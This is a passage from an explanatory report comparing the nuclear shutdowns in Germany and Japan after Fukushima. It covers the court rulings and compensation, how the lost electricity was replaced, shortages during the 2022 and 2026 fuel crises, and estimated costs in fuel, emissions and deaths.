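| 2017 | Gundremmingen B |
| 2019 | Philippsburg 2 |
| 2021 | Grohnde, Gundremmingen C, Brokdorf |
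| April 2023 (planned for the end of 2022) | Isar 2, Emsland, Neckarwestheim 2 |

Parliament voted before some of the technical work was finished. Germany sent the European Commission its final report for the EU-wide stress test on 31 December 2011, according to *The European stress test in Germany*, a page on an official information portal. The report found the plants highly robust, but the eight reactors had already lost their licences.

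Fixed dates also made the later closures harder to undo. German operators normally had to carry out a thorough safety review every ten years. Renneberg (2024) notes in *Sicherheitsaspekte der Entscheidungsalternativen zum Primärenergiemix nach dem 24. Februar 2022*, an expert opinion for a parliamentary inquiry, that lawmakers in 2011 waived the review due by the end of 2019 for the last three reactors because these were going to close at the end of 2022 anyway. The waiver was sensible at the time, but when the gas crisis of 2022 made people ask whether the three could run longer, they had gone thirteen years without a full review.

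The phase-out was set by ordinary law rather than the constitution, so parliament could change it by passing another law. It did so once, letting the last three reactors run until 15 April 2023, three and a half months past the original date.

### What the state had to pay for

RWE won its case over the moratorium, but too late to restart the reactors. On 27 February 2013, Hesse's highest administrative court ruled both Biblis orders unlawful because the ministry had not given RWE a proper hearing before issuing them. The court also found that the legal conditions for a stop had not been met, that the ministry had misused its discretion, and that a three-month closure was disproportionate. Schulze had made similar objections in 2011. The Federal Administrative Court rejected Hesse's appeal in December 2013 because the lack of a proper hearing was enough to make the orders unlawful, according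 to World Nuclear News' *German nuclear shutdown unlawful* (2014).

The ruling allowed RWE to seek damages. Power Magazine's *Forced Closure of Nuclear Plant Is Unlawful, German Supreme Court Rules* (2014) reports that analysts expected a claim of about €187 million and that no other utility had challenged the moratorium in court. Although the moratorium was unlawful, it had in effect kept the reactors off until parliament could lawfully order them shut.

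In the larger dispute, E.ON, RWE and Vattenfall complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that the phase-out law itself had taken their property. Vattenfall belongs to the Swedish state, and state-owned companies cannot normally invoke the right to property in Germany. The court made an exception because Vattenfall would otherwise have had no legal remedy against the law.

On 6 December 2016 the court upheld most of the law. According to its press release, *The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act* (2016), closing the reactors was not an expropriation, because neither the state nor anyone else had acquired what the companies lost. The state could therefore limit how they used their property, as long as it treated them fairly. The judges also ruled that parliament could react to Fukushima without new evidence of danger in Germany. When regulating a high-risk technology that depends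 on public acceptance, lawmakers may give weight to an event that only changes people's awareness of the risk.

The companies had lost several different things, and the court treated them differently.

| Loss | Did the state owe a remedy? | The court's reason |
|---|---|---|
| The extra allowances of December 2010 | No | Parliament had granted them as a political choice, and the companies had held them for only a few months |
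| Allowances of 2002 that two companies could not use up in their own reactors before the closing dates | Yes | They were compensation for the first phase-out, and competitors could use theirs in full |
| Investments made between December 2010 and 16 March 2011 in reliance on the extension | Yes | Parliament had itself encouraged them |

The extension in the first row accounted for most of the money. At the 2010 rate of output, the reactors would have generated nearly 1,700 TWh in twelve more years. At a profit of €10 per megawatt-hour, a figure chosen only for illustration, the extension would have been worth about €17 billion to the companies. If it had been in force for five years before the accident, the companies would have had time to invest and plan around it, and the court might well have given more weight to their reliance on it.

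The second row was largely an avoidable mistake. The judges noted that parliament could have let each company use up its 2002 allowances by staggering the closing dates differently, without moving the end of the phase-out.

Payment took a long time. The court gave parliament until 30 June 2018 to fix the law. Parliament passed an amendment that July, but the court announced in *The Sixteenth Amendment of 10 July 2018* (2020) that the amendment had never taken effect and that lawmakers had to try again. Vattenfall had meanwhile brought an arbitration claim against Germany at ICSID, the World Bank's centre for investment disputes in Washington. Foreign investors, unlike purely German companies, can use ICSID to seek damages from Germany without relying on German courts.

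In March 2021 the government agreed to pay the utilities about €2.4 billion in a settlement that also ended the arbitration. The payment compensated them for the allowances and investments affected by the state's change of policy. It does not include the cost of replacing the reactors' electricity.

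## What replaced the lost electricity, and did supply hold?

Replacing the reactors' electricity was a physical problem before it was a financial one. At every moment, the plants on a grid have to generate as much electricity as customers are using. When reactors stop, other plants have to produce more, the country has to import more, or customers have to use less. Whatever these do not cover is the shortfall:

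shortfall = lost output − extra output from other plants − extra imports − reduced demand

In the first months, nearly all the extra output comes from existing plants that were idle or running only part of the time. New plants add to it over several years. If supply still falls short of demand, the grid operator has to cut off some customers to keep the whole grid from failing.

The formula can be applied to a whole year, in terawatt-hours, to find what replaced the reactors' output, and to the hour of peak demand, in gigawatts, to find whether supply met demand.

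### Japan's balance from 2010 to 2013

Japan has no power lines to other countries, so it could not import electricity. The International Energy Agency, an energy-policy body separate from the IAEA, lists Japan's output by source for each year in its review of the country, IEA (2016). Subtracting the 2010 figures gives these changes:

| Change since 2010, in TWh | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
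| Lost nuclear output | 186 | 272 | 279 |
| Extra output from gas | 69 | 91 | 89 |
| Extra output from oil | 65 | 94 | 59 |
| Extra output from coal | −18 | 5 | 39 |
| Extra output from renewables and waste | 4 | −1 | 10 |
| Extra imports | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reduced demand | 66 | 84 | 81 |

Before rounding, the sum for 2013 is 278.9 − 197.5 − 0 − 81.4 = 0. The yearly sum always comes to zero because people can only use electricity that was generated. The last row therefore includes demand that went unmet during blackouts, though those of March 2011 were probably too short to add much.

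Fossil fuels covered about two thirds of the lost nuclear output in 2013, lower demand covered 29%, and renewables covered less than 4%. At first, almost all of the replacement power came from gas and oil. Coal output fell in 2011, when the disaster put some coal plants out of action, and the EIA found that Japan was burning about as much coal in early 2012 as before the accident. Coal plants already ran most of the time, so they could produce little more.

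World Nuclear News' *Japan continues to count cost of idled reactors* reports that the fossil share of Japan's electricity rose from 62% in fiscal 2010 to 88% in fiscal 2013. Its peak figure of 92.2% for fiscal 2012 looks too high, because the IEA's figures come to 87% for calendar 2012.

It is harder to say how much of this fossil generation the shutdown caused. Japan's economy ministry assumed that fossil plants had to replace all 266 TWh that the reactors would have produced in fiscal 2015. The Renewable Energy Institute's *A Comparative Analysis of the Government's Estimate* (2016) objects that the main utilities' fossil output was only 127 TWh higher that year than in fiscal 2010, because people were using less electricity and renewables had grown. The institute advocates renewables, and concedes that its figures omit smaller suppliers, to which some customers may have moved. But the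 IEA's provisional figures for the whole country in 2015 show an even smaller rise, of 99 TWh.

The dispute depends on what would have happened if the reactors had kept running, which these numbers can't show. If demand would have fallen and solar power would have grown anyway, the reactors would have displaced fossil fuel nearly one for one, and the ministry's figure is about right. If people saved electricity because of the shortage, the institute is closer. Japan's demand had peaked in 2007, before the accident, but it fell by 5.9% in 2011 alone, during a national saving campaign. The answer is probably somewhere between the two, and any estimate of what the shutdown cost depends on how much fossil fuel the reactors would have displaced.

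### Why Japan had plants to spare

Over 60% of the plants serving Japan's power industry in 1973 burned oil, according to JEPIC, an information centre for the industry. After the oil crises of the 1970s, the country turned to gas and nuclear power and kept many oil plants for peak demand and emergencies. Most of these plants still worked, though they were expensive to run and, by the time of the IEA's review, 35 years old on average.

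JAIF puts the utilities' oil-fired capacity at 44 GW in March 2015. Plants of that size running nonstop would produce about 390 TWh a year. Japan got 101 TWh from oil in 2010, about a quarter of that, and 195 TWh in 2012, about half. In March 2015 the utilities' oil, gas and coal plants had a combined capacity of 159.4 GW, while expected peak demand that summer was 158.8 GW. These plants could not all run at full capacity at once, but Japan also had 48 GW of hydropower.

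The reserve was larger because each region had a monopoly utility with weak links to its neighbours, so each utility had to keep enough plants for its own emergencies. Haarscher, Bruner and colleagues make this point about TEPCO in *The Japanese Electricity System 15 months After March 11th 2011* (2014), a study with financial support from the French reactor builder AREVA.

Spare plants also need fuel. Japan's LNG imports rose from 70 million tonnes in 2010 to 87.5 million in 2013, and the country's import terminals still ran at only 48% of capacity, because companies had built them for seasonal peaks. Qatar, Russia, Australia and Indonesia offered extra gas soon after the earthquake. Other Japanese companies and South Korea's KOGAS diverted cargoes to TEPCO.

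Japan withstood the abrupt stop because it had spare capacity that had been built for other reasons. Without it, Japan would have had to give up nearly 280 TWh a year, a quarter of its electricity, because it could hardly have built replacements for its reactors in fourteen months.

### The blackouts of March 2011

Supply failed at first. The earthquake and tsunami shut down 10.2 GW of TEPCO's nuclear capacity and 8.4 GW of its gas, oil and coal capacity, so almost half of the lost capacity was not nuclear. On 14 March the company began rolling blackouts. It divided its region into five groups and cut power to each in turn, for up to three hours, so that the rest of the grid could keep running.

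The blackouts lasted until 28 March and went badly. TEPCO could switch off whole sections of the grid but not single buildings, which put small clinics and traffic management at risk. The company spared central Tokyo, where the ministries and many head offices are, but at first made no exception for railways, and many people could not get to work. Ryosuke Takahashi (2012), in *Response of Japanese energy providers*, adds that TEPCO decided each morning whether to carry out that day's cuts, so businesses warned of a cut had to prepare for it even if their power stayed on.

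The inspections that idled the other reactors over the next fourteen months caused no blackouts like these. They shut reactors down one at a time on known dates, while TEPCO had lost 18.6 GW in an afternoon. The speed of the loss mattered more than its total size, because repairs, fuel contracts and energy saving all take weeks or months to arrange.

### The summer of 2011

By mid-May TEPCO expected to have 53.8 GW for the summer, after sending some power to its northern neighbour, Tohoku Electric. TEPCO's peak demand the summer before had been 60 GW, leaving a shortfall of 6.2 GW, or about 10%. The Cabinet Secretariat (2011) put the shortfall for all of eastern Japan at 5.85 GW, or 7.3% of peak demand.

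To reach 53.8 GW, TEPCO was repairing three damaged plants with a combined capacity of 9.2 GW, reopening another that it had mothballed in 2010, and installing emergency gas turbines and diesel generators. The government helped by waiving environmental assessments for new emergency plants and letting utilities postpone inspections of gas, oil and coal plants by up to a year, so that the plants could keep running through the summer. Reactors still shut down for inspection, as the law required.

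Old plants were running much harder than usual, and TEPCO's *Invocation of Article 27 of Electricity Business Act* (2011) warned that some might break down. The government therefore aimed to cut demand by 15%, to leave a buffer. Customers with contracts of 500 kilowatts or more were legally required to cut their use by that amount on weekdays between 9 a.m. and 8 p.m. Companies that deliberately broke the order risked a fine of up to ¥1 million, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Without Nuclear Plants Japan Faces Summer Power Restrictions*. The government had last imposed such limits 37 years earlier, during the first oil crisis. It asked small businesses and households to cut their use by 15% too, but did not require it.

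| Customers in the Tokyo area | Target | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Large users | 15%, compulsory | 27–29% |
| Small businesses | 15%, voluntary | 19% |
| Households | 15%, voluntary | 6–11% |

Haarscher and colleagues, who made these estimates, attribute part of the fall to a cooler summer, including about a quarter of the August fall. But weather cannot explain the fall in peak demand. Hiroshi Takahashi shows that demand in TEPCO's area peaked at 49.2 GW on 18 August 2011, 18% below the 2010 peak, even though the day was slightly hotter. That left a reserve margin of about 9%, based on the 53.8 GW of supply TEPCO had expected to have. In 2012, after the compulsory order had ended, the peak was still only 50.8 GW.

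Large firms moved work to nights and weekends, rented generators, or shifted production to western Japan. One electronics manufacturer spent about ¥4 billion on such measures. Most households found it easier to save electricity, mainly by using less lighting and air conditioning, and only 5.8% of survey respondents called it difficult. The order worked, but it was so disruptive that the government relied on voluntary targets the following winter.

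### The divided grid

Tokyo could get little electricity from the rest of the country. Eastern Japan's grid runs at 50 hertz and western Japan's at 60, because in the nineteenth century Tokyo bought its generators from Germany and Osaka bought its from the United States. Electricity can cross between the two grids only through frequency converters, which in 2011 had a combined capacity of 1.13 GW, less than 2% of TEPCO's peak demand. Haarscher and colleagues cite an executive at a Mitsubishi company who said that western utilities could have covered TEPCO's peak if the links had existed.

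That was true in March but much less so by summer. As reactors in the west came due for inspection and stayed off, the reserve margin of the six utilities there fell to 0%, and Kansai Electric's to minus 6.2%, according to Japan for Sustainability. The margin would normally have been above 8%.

Utilities within western Japan could share power with each other. On 3 February 2012, a 2.3 GW gas plant in Oita, on Kyushu, failed without warning. Six other companies sent Kyushu Electric 2.4 GW and prevented a large blackout. The converters linking eastern and western Japan could have carried less than half of that.

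Supply held in summer 2012, although forecasts that assumed no reactors would run had given nine utilities 163 GW of supply for 172 GW of demand, and Kansai only 25.3 GW for 29.6 GW. The two Ohi reactors helped in Kansai, but elsewhere supply held mainly because demand was lower than forecast. The forecast for TEPCO had assumed a peak of 57.4 GW, 6.6 GW more than the actual one. Such forecasts are better read as estimates of how much electricity people will have to save than as predictions of blackouts. Spare plants replaced most of the lost electricity, but Japan would not have managed in the tightest hours if people had not saved electricity.

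### Germany's first years and its decade

Power lines connect Germany to most of its neighbours, an advantage that Japan lacked. Germany had also been exporting more electricity than it imported, so it could replace some of its lost output by exporting less. In the formula, lower exports count as extra imports.

In the weeks after the moratorium, Germany began importing more electricity than it exported. Over the whole of 2011, nuclear output fell by about 32 TWh, renewables rose by nearly 20 TWh, and net exports fell by more than 10 TWh. Coal-fired output hardly changed that year but rose afterwards. By 2013, nuclear output was about 43 TWh lower than in 2010, while renewables were up by about 47 TWh and coal and lignite by about 25 TWh. By then Germany was exporting more electricity than before the accident and burning less gas. Coal was cheap compared with gas, and the permits European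 power companies must buy for their carbon emissions were cheap too.

Over the longer run, Germany seems to have replaced its nuclear power and much of its coal with renewables, though in 2013 it might have looked as if coal was replacing nuclear. By 2023, the year the last reactors closed, renewables were producing about 270 TWh a year, up from about 105 TWh in 2010, and output from coal and lignite had fallen by more than half.

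Neither comparison isolates the effect of the phase-out. German law had subsidised renewables since 2000, so most of the new wind and solar plants would probably have been built even if the reactors had kept running. In that case, a terawatt-hour of nuclear electricity could have replaced one from coal or gas, in Germany or in a neighbouring country. Renewables grew enough to cover the lost nuclear output, but with the reactors still running, that growth could have allowed coal plants to close sooner.

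Germany maintained supply with far less difficulty than Japan. The average customer went without power for about 15 minutes a year both before and after the eight reactors closed. During a severe cold spell in February 2012, grid operators had to call on reserve plants, including some in Austria. Germany had lost only 8.5 GW at once, out of a much larger fleet, and the other nine reactors closed over almost twelve years.

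### Germany in the gas crisis of 2022

A country can get through a nuclear shutdown and still be more vulnerable to the next energy shock. Germany faced such a shock in 2022, when Russia, which had supplied more than half of its gas, cut deliveries from June and stopped the flow through the Nord Stream 1 pipeline at the end of August.

Even Germany's whole former reactor fleet could have replaced only a small part of the gas the country used, because most of it went to heating and industry. Gas plants generated about 80 TWh of electricity in Germany in 2022. If they converted half of the energy in their fuel into electricity, they burned about 160 TWh of the roughly 850 TWh of gas that Germany used. Reactors could therefore have saved less than a fifth of the gas, and the limit was lower still because many gas plants also heat homes.

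The reactor closures tightened Germany's electricity supply. Germany had closed three of its last six reactors, each about 1.4 GW, at the end of 2021, and the government briefly kept the other three running past their closing date. It also brought coal plants back from reserve. As in Japan, old plants that burned a different fuel kept the country supplied.

Keeping its reactors did not guarantee France a secure electricity supply in 2022 either. Faults and maintenance took more than half of them offline for part of the year, and France, normally a large exporter, bought electricity from Germany.

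After the last three reactors closed in April 2023, Germany became a net importer of electricity for the first time in about two decades. Its net imports that year were around 10 TWh, or 2% of its consumption. The three reactors could have produced about three times that in a full year, so the closure probably explains the change. But Germany had idle coal and gas plants and imported because it was cheaper, so the imports do not mean that it could no longer supply itself.

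### Tokyo in 2022

The shortages around Tokyo in the same year are easier to blame on the missing reactors. On 16 March 2022, another strong earthquake off Fukushima stopped several coal and gas plants. Six days later, in unusually cold weather, the government issued its first warning of a power shortage, for the Tokyo and Tohoku regions, and asked people to save electricity. During a heatwave in late June, it issued milder alerts for Tokyo for several days. The region avoided rolling blackouts both times.

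TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, on the opposite coast from the earthquake, has seven reactors with a combined 8.2 GW, and none was running. Even two or three would have eased the shortage considerably. With those reactors running, the earthquake and the weather would probably have caused little trouble.

Japan had also lost some of the reserve capacity that had helped it in 2011, because utilities had been retiring old oil plants. These plants cost money to maintain and seldom ran once solar power had spread and demand had fallen, so utilities had no strong commercial reason to keep them for emergencies.

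### The fuel disruption of 2026

The war between the United States, Israel and Iran then tested Japan's dependence on imported fuel. Since the start of March 2026, the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Persian Gulf, has been effectively closed to most tankers. Gas plants need regular shipments, while reactors can run for a long time on fuel already in the country. *Japan's Strategic Energy Plan* gives the utilities' stocks around 2012 as about 13 days of LNG, 33 days of coal and 67 days of oil, compared with about two years of uranium.

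Oil was the larger problem for Japan as a whole. The Japan News' *Strait of Hormuz Closure Shakes Markets* (2026) reports that the country gets over 90% of its crude oil from the Middle East and had 254 days' worth of oil in reserve. Most of the oil shock would have hit Japan even if its reactors had kept running. Oil plants produce only about 7% of its electricity, according to a post by Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi that Japan Beyond Coal translated, and reactors cannot fuel cars or ships. *Iran Conflict a Blow to Japan's Energy Supply* therefore gives the reactors too much weight when it names the reduced use of nuclear power as a notable reason why oil is still Japan's largest energy source.

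Gas is different, because reactors can replace it. Japan had been receiving about 4 million tonnes of LNG a year through the strait, or 6% of its LNG imports. CNA's *Japan risks summer power crunch due to Middle East LNG disruptions* cites an analyst's estimate that gas from Qatar and the United Arab Emirates provided about 3.5% of Japan's electricity, enough to affect the summer reserve margin. Qatar had supplied much of the extra gas after Fukushima, but Japan had since relied more on other countries, above all Australia.

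The economy ministry estimates that a 1 GW reactor saves 850,000 tonnes of gas a year, according to Argus Media. Japan had restarted 15 of its 33 operable reactors by March 2026. If the other 18 average about 1 GW each, running them could have saved some 15 million tonnes a year, nearly four times what came through the strait. Some of their output would have replaced coal instead of gas, but Japan could still have avoided the physical shortage of gas by running its idle reactors.

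Without them, Japan turned to coal again. From April the government lifted limits on less efficient coal plants. *Japan to relax rules from April to boost coal-fired power* (Gas Processing News, 2026) says this could save about 0.5 million tonnes of LNG a year. A single 1 GW reactor would save more. *Japan Allows More Coal-Fired Power to Cope With Energy Shock* (Oda, 2026) reports that this change and higher output from the partly restarted Kashiwazaki-Kariwa nuclear plant would together offset about 40% of the gas lost through the strait. On these figures, the nuclear plant accounts for more than two thirds of the saving.

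By mid-May, coal plants were producing 17% more than a year earlier and gas plants 10% less (Bloomberg, *Japan's Coal Power Generation Climbs as War Makes LNG Expensive*, 2026). According to the Atlantic Council's *How Japan is managing the energy shock*, Japan got through the first four months with relative ease, though with heavy economic damage. Two large electricity retailers, Tokyo Gas and Eneos Power, temporarily stopped accepting new industrial customers because fuel markets were uncertain.

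More reactors would have only partly protected Japan from high prices, because it would still have had to buy about 50 million tonnes of LNG a year at market prices. *Japan's diversified LNG procurement strategy cannot fully shield it* (James and Miyamoto, 2026) reports that after Russia invaded Ukraine, Japan's LNG bill rose by 98% in yen between 2021 and 2022, while the volume fell by 3%. Running the idle reactors would have reduced the amount of gas Japan had to buy at such prices by perhaps a fifth, but would not have prevented the rise.

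In 2026 Germany was exposed mostly to higher prices. It gets most of its gas by pipeline, chiefly from Norway, and most of its LNG from the United States, so the closed strait blocked little of its supply. But LNG tankers can sail to either Europe or Asia, so when Asian buyers compete for fewer available cargoes, Europeans pay more too. By the Japanese ministry's estimate, Germany's last three reactors, with about 4 GW between them, could have saved up to 3.4 million tonnes of gas a year. Japan could still restart its idle reactors, but Germany had given up that option in 2023.

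## What did the shutdowns cost in money and lives?

The largest financial cost of Japan's shutdown was the gas, oil and coal that other plants burned to replace the reactors' output. Japan's economy ministry estimated this cost at ¥3.6 trillion for fiscal 2013 (April 2013 to March 2014). That was about ¥30,000 per person, according to *Japan's Strategic Energy Plan*. The Renewable Energy Institute, then called the Japan Renewable Energy Foundation, estimated ¥2.4 trillion for the same year. Pricing the replacement fuel for a single reactor helps show why the two estimates differ.

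### The gas to replace one reactor

In 2013 Japan imported 87.5 million tonnes of LNG for ¥7.1 trillion, according to World Nuclear News' *Japan still counting Fukushima energy cost*. That comes to about ¥81,000 a tonne. The ministry's slides in *Japan's Strategic Energy Plan* give 950,000 tonnes as the gas needed to match a 1 GW reactor, so the gas for a year costs

950,000 tonnes × ¥81,000 = ¥77 billion.

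A tonne of LNG holds about 15 megawatt-hours of heat, and a gas plant turns roughly half of that into electricity. So 950,000 tonnes yield about 7.1 TWh, which a 1 GW reactor produces if it runs at full power for 81% of the year. (The ministry's more recent figure of 850,000 tonnes would bring the cost down to ¥69 billion, probably because newer gas plants waste less heat.)

Japan's reactors generated an average of 274.8 TWh a year in fiscal 2008 to 2010, about 64% of their maximum. Replacing all of that with gas would take about 37 million tonnes a year and cost about ¥3.0 trillion. Multiplying ¥77 billion per GW by the fleet's 49 GW gives ¥3.8 trillion, which is too high because it assumes more output than the reactors produced.

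Oil use and rising gas prices can explain the remaining gap to the ministry's ¥3.6 trillion. Oil supplied about 30% of the extra fossil output in 2013, and electricity from oil costs more than electricity from gas. The price of LNG was also still rising, to about ¥88,000 a tonne by March 2014. The idle reactors saved uranium, but at roughly ¥1 per kilowatt-hour this reduced the cost by only about ¥0.3 trillion. The ministry's figure is therefore reasonable if fossil plants had to replace all 274.8 TWh.

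### The dispute over the fuel bill

The Japan Renewable Energy Foundation disputed the ministry's estimate that the shutdowns cost ¥3.6 trillion. In *Is the Shutdown of Nuclear Reactors Really Costing 3.6 Trillion Yen?* (2014), it pointed out that fossil output had risen by about 30% less than the ministry assumed, because people were saving electricity. Reducing the ministry's estimate by 30% gives ¥2.5 trillion, close to the foundation's own figure.

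The institute also objected to counting higher fuel prices as a cost of the shutdown. Gas had become more expensive and the yen had weakened, and the institute did not think the shutdown was to blame for either. Between 2012 and 2013, the volume of Japan's LNG imports grew by only 0.2%, but their value in yen grew by 17.5%. Excluding the rise in fuel prices since 2010, the institute put the extra cost at ¥1.6 trillion.

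The two sides repeated the argument every year. A researcher at the Renewable Energy Institute updated its estimate under the same title (Wakeyama, 2015), and the institute updated it again in 2016.

| Fiscal year | Ministry, trillion yen | Institute, trillion yen | Institute, without higher fuel prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 2014 | 3.4 | 1.8 | about 1.0 |
| 2015 | 1.8 | 0.9 | – |
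| 2016 (forecast) | 1.3 | −0.3 | – |

The ministry estimated how much less Japan would have spent on fuel if its reactors had been running, while the institute measured how much more Japan spent than in 2010. The ministry's comparison is the right one for the cost of a shutdown, as the last row of the table shows. In 2016 the institute expected the fuel bill to be lower than before the accident because fuel had become cheap. Its comparison therefore gives the shutdowns a negative cost, even though nearly all the reactors were still off and running them would have saved fuel.

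The objection about prices seems weak for the same reason. Japan paid 2013 prices for every extra tonne it burned in 2013, whatever caused those prices. Its sudden demand for another 17.5 million tonnes of LNG a year may have raised gas prices in Asia, an effect neither side counted.

The objection about energy saving is stronger, to the extent that people saved electricity only because of the shortage. But people also lose something when they go without electricity. The ministry also assumed that the fleet would have produced as much as it did before the accident, although the accident had wrecked four of its 54 reactors.

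The fuel cost for fiscal 2013 was therefore probably between ¥2.4 trillion and ¥3.6 trillion, or 0.5% to 0.7% of Japan's GDP. That is a serious expense, but one a rich country can afford. By the ministry's estimates, the cost fell by almost two thirds in three years. Most of that drop came from lower fuel prices, since Japan had restarted very few reactors.

At first the power companies absorbed much of the cost. In October 2012 the ministry projected that the nine utilities with reactors would spend up to ¥3.2 trillion extra on fuel that fiscal year, and that three of them would lose a large part of their net assets, according to The Japan Times' *Utilities brace for poor bottom lines* (2012). Customers later paid more for electricity. World Nuclear News reports that by fiscal 2013 prices had risen 19.4% for households and 28.4% for industry since fiscal 2010.

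### The trade deficit and carbon emissions

Japan had a trade surplus of ¥6.6 trillion in 2010, then deficits of ¥2.6 trillion in 2011, ¥6.9 trillion in 2012 and ¥11.5 trillion in 2013. World Nuclear News attributes the 2013 deficit largely to the extra fuel, "directly and indirectly". This overstates the effect of the shutdown, because Japan would still have had a deficit of about ¥8 trillion without the extra fuel, which the ministry says cost ¥3.6 trillion.

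Japan's trade balance in 2013 was a small difference between two large sums, imports of ¥81.3 trillion and exports of ¥69.8 trillion, so the change since 2010 is more informative. The balance worsened by ¥18.1 trillion in those three years, and the extra fuel accounts for between 13% and 20% of that, depending on the estimate. The government slides attribute ¥10.0 trillion to fossil fuel imports as a whole, but that includes oil for cars and factories, and higher prices for fuel that Japan would have bought anyway. Japan could also afford the deficit. Its current account, which adds income from foreign investments to the trade balance, still had a surplus of ¥3.2 trillion in 2013, although that was the smallest since 1985.

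Carbon dioxide emissions from Japan's power companies also rose, from 374 million tonnes in fiscal 2010 to 484 million in fiscal 2013, according to the economy ministry (METI, 2015). This increase of 110 million tonnes, or 29%, outweighed a small fall in emissions from the rest of Japan's energy use.

As with fuel, the rise in emissions since 2010 may understate the shutdown's effect. Fossil output grew by about 198 TWh, so each extra terawatt-hour added roughly 0.56 million tonnes. If the reactors had kept running and their 279 TWh had all displaced fossil generation, emissions would have been about 155 million tonnes a year lower.

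### Deaths from dearer electricity

People use electricity to stay warm in winter and cool in summer, and old people in particular can die if they use too little. Economists have tried to estimate how many people died this way after the shutdowns.

In *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021) studied how higher electricity prices affected consumption and deaths. Prices rose by around 10% in regions that had hardly used nuclear power and by up to 40% in regions that had depended on it. Consumption dropped a month or two after each price rise, most sharply in winter. They found that very cold days killed more people when electricity was more expensive, but that higher prices had little effect on deaths on hot days. They describe their method in a research brief for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

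From this they calculated that higher prices caused at least 1,280 deaths from 2011 to 2014 in Japan's 21 largest cities, which have 28% of the population. If people elsewhere in Japan responded the same way, the national total would be about 4,600, or roughly 1,100 a year.

These numbers come from the 2019 working paper and should be treated with caution. In it, the economists claimed that the price rise had killed more people than the accident, whose toll they put at 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation. The abstract of the published article omits that claim and gives no death count. With the higher figure of somewhat under 2,350 evacuation deaths, the claim holds only if one extrapolates from the large cities to the whole country. That is a big step because many homes in the colder and more rural parts of Japan burn kerosene for heat. The shutdown was also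 not the only cause of the price rise, which the ministry blamed in part on higher world fuel prices and a surcharge for renewables.

### Deaths from saving electricity

He and Tanaka (2023) give a much larger estimate in *Energy Saving May Kill*. They estimate that the government's campaigns to save electricity led to nearly 7,710 premature deaths a year.

Each summer the government set an electricity-saving target for each region, based largely on how much the region had relied on nuclear power. Kansai, which had generated half its electricity from reactors, had an average target of 10%, while Chubu, which had generated less than a tenth that way, had 3.4%. He and Tanaka used these differences to separate the effect of the campaigns from the effect of the weather. They took monthly deaths from 2008 to 2015 in 44 of Japan's 47 prefectures, leaving out the three that the tsunami hit hardest.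 For each prefecture they estimated how many more people died when a month had an extra hot or cold day, and then whether a higher saving target made such days deadlier.

It did, especially in hot weather. The next table shows the deaths that one additional hot day causes in that month and the next two, compared with a day at 15–20°C.

| Average temperature of the day | Days a year | Deaths per 100,000 people, no campaign | With the average target of 8.2% |
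|---|---|---|---|
| 25–30°C | 55 | 0.038 | 0.102 |
| Above 30°C | 3 | 0.093 | 0.245 |

The days above 30°C were the most dangerous, but there were only about three a year. Multiplying the increase in each row by the number of days gives about 4 extra deaths per 100,000 people, or around 5,000 in a country of 127 million. Almost nine tenths of these deaths come from the ordinary hot days in the first row. The total roughly matches eceee's *Energy saving policies could put lives at risk as global heating intensifies*, which reports that about 60% of the 7,710 deaths fell in summer.

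Reduced air conditioning could plausibly explain the extra deaths. Air conditioning used about half of homes' summer electricity, and the government asked people to set it to 28°C or use a fan instead. In and around Tokyo and Tohoku, the average setting rose from 24.1°C to 26.4°C in the first summer. According to He and Tanaka, the average electricity-saving target increased ambulance calls for heatstroke by an estimated 49% on days above 30°C. Nearly all the extra deaths were among people aged 65 or older.

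The estimate of 5,000 heat deaths a year is much less certain than the explanation, because it depends on deaths in later months. If one counts only deaths in the same month as the heat, the campaigns made days of 25–30°C hardly any deadlier, and the effect is too small to distinguish from zero. The same multiplication then gives about 600 deaths a year. He and Tanaka had good reason to include later months, since heat may weaken people who die some time afterwards. But heat usually kills within days, so it is a little odd that most of the toll appears only when later months are included.

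The timing of the campaigns' effect also raises a question. The effect appears only after the accident, as expected, but it was largest from 2013 to 2015, after the summers when electricity supply was tightest.

Even the low figure of 600 deaths a summer would total 3,000 over five summers, more than the evacuation caused. The government might have prevented many of these deaths without restarting any reactors, for instance by telling old people to leave their air conditioning on.

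The 7,710 deaths already include some due to higher prices, because regions with high saving targets also tended to have large price rises. Adding them to the deaths that Neidell and colleagues attribute to prices would therefore count some deaths twice. According to He and Tanaka, prices explain only 10% to 30% of the fall in consumption, and appeals and social pressure explain most of the rest. This may be why Neidell and colleagues, who looked only at prices, found no extra deaths in the heat.

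Air pollution from the additional fossil plants may have killed people in Japan as well. He and Tanaka found no significant change in fine particles where targets were higher, but their margin of error includes increases of up to about 9%. Their comparison is also weak evidence about pollution near the power plants, which were often far from the regions' cities.

### Deaths from coal smoke in Germany

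*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2019), the best-known study of Germany, identifies air pollution as the main cost of the closures. A simple comparison of before and after would miss this cost. Germany closed ten of its 17 reactors between 2010 and 2017, yet its coal plants produced about as much electricity in 2017 as in 2010, its net exports grew from 3.5 to 33.5 TWh, and wholesale electricity prices fell by about 40%.

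But Germany had more than doubled its renewable capacity in those years, and coal had become cheaper. The economists needed to know what the power plants would have done in the same years, with the same weather and fuel prices, if the reactors had stayed open. They estimated this as follows:

1. They collected hourly data on electricity demand, wind and solar output, weather, fuel prices and power plant operations, along with each plant's running costs.
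2. They trained a machine learning algorithm on these data to predict how much each plant would produce in any given hour.
3. They used it to predict every plant's output twice, once with the reactors closed and once with them running. With the reactors running, the other plants have less demand left to meet.
4. They worked out what the difference meant for fuel costs, trade with neighbouring countries, carbon emissions and air pollution around each plant.
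5. They estimated how many people the added pollution killed and put a monetary value on those deaths.

According to the working paper's estimates, German coal plants and net imports replaced most of the closed reactors' output. The estimated total cost was about 12 billion dollars a year, more than 70% of it from about 1,100 air pollution deaths a year.

The 12 billion dollar estimate depends heavily on the value assigned to a life. Seventy percent of it divided by 1,100 deaths is about 7.6 million dollars per death, within the range that governments use. Air pollution kills mostly people who are old or already ill, so valuing the years they lost, instead of valuing every death equally, would lower the estimate. The predictions for individual plants are also less certain before 2015, because no hourly data on them existed.

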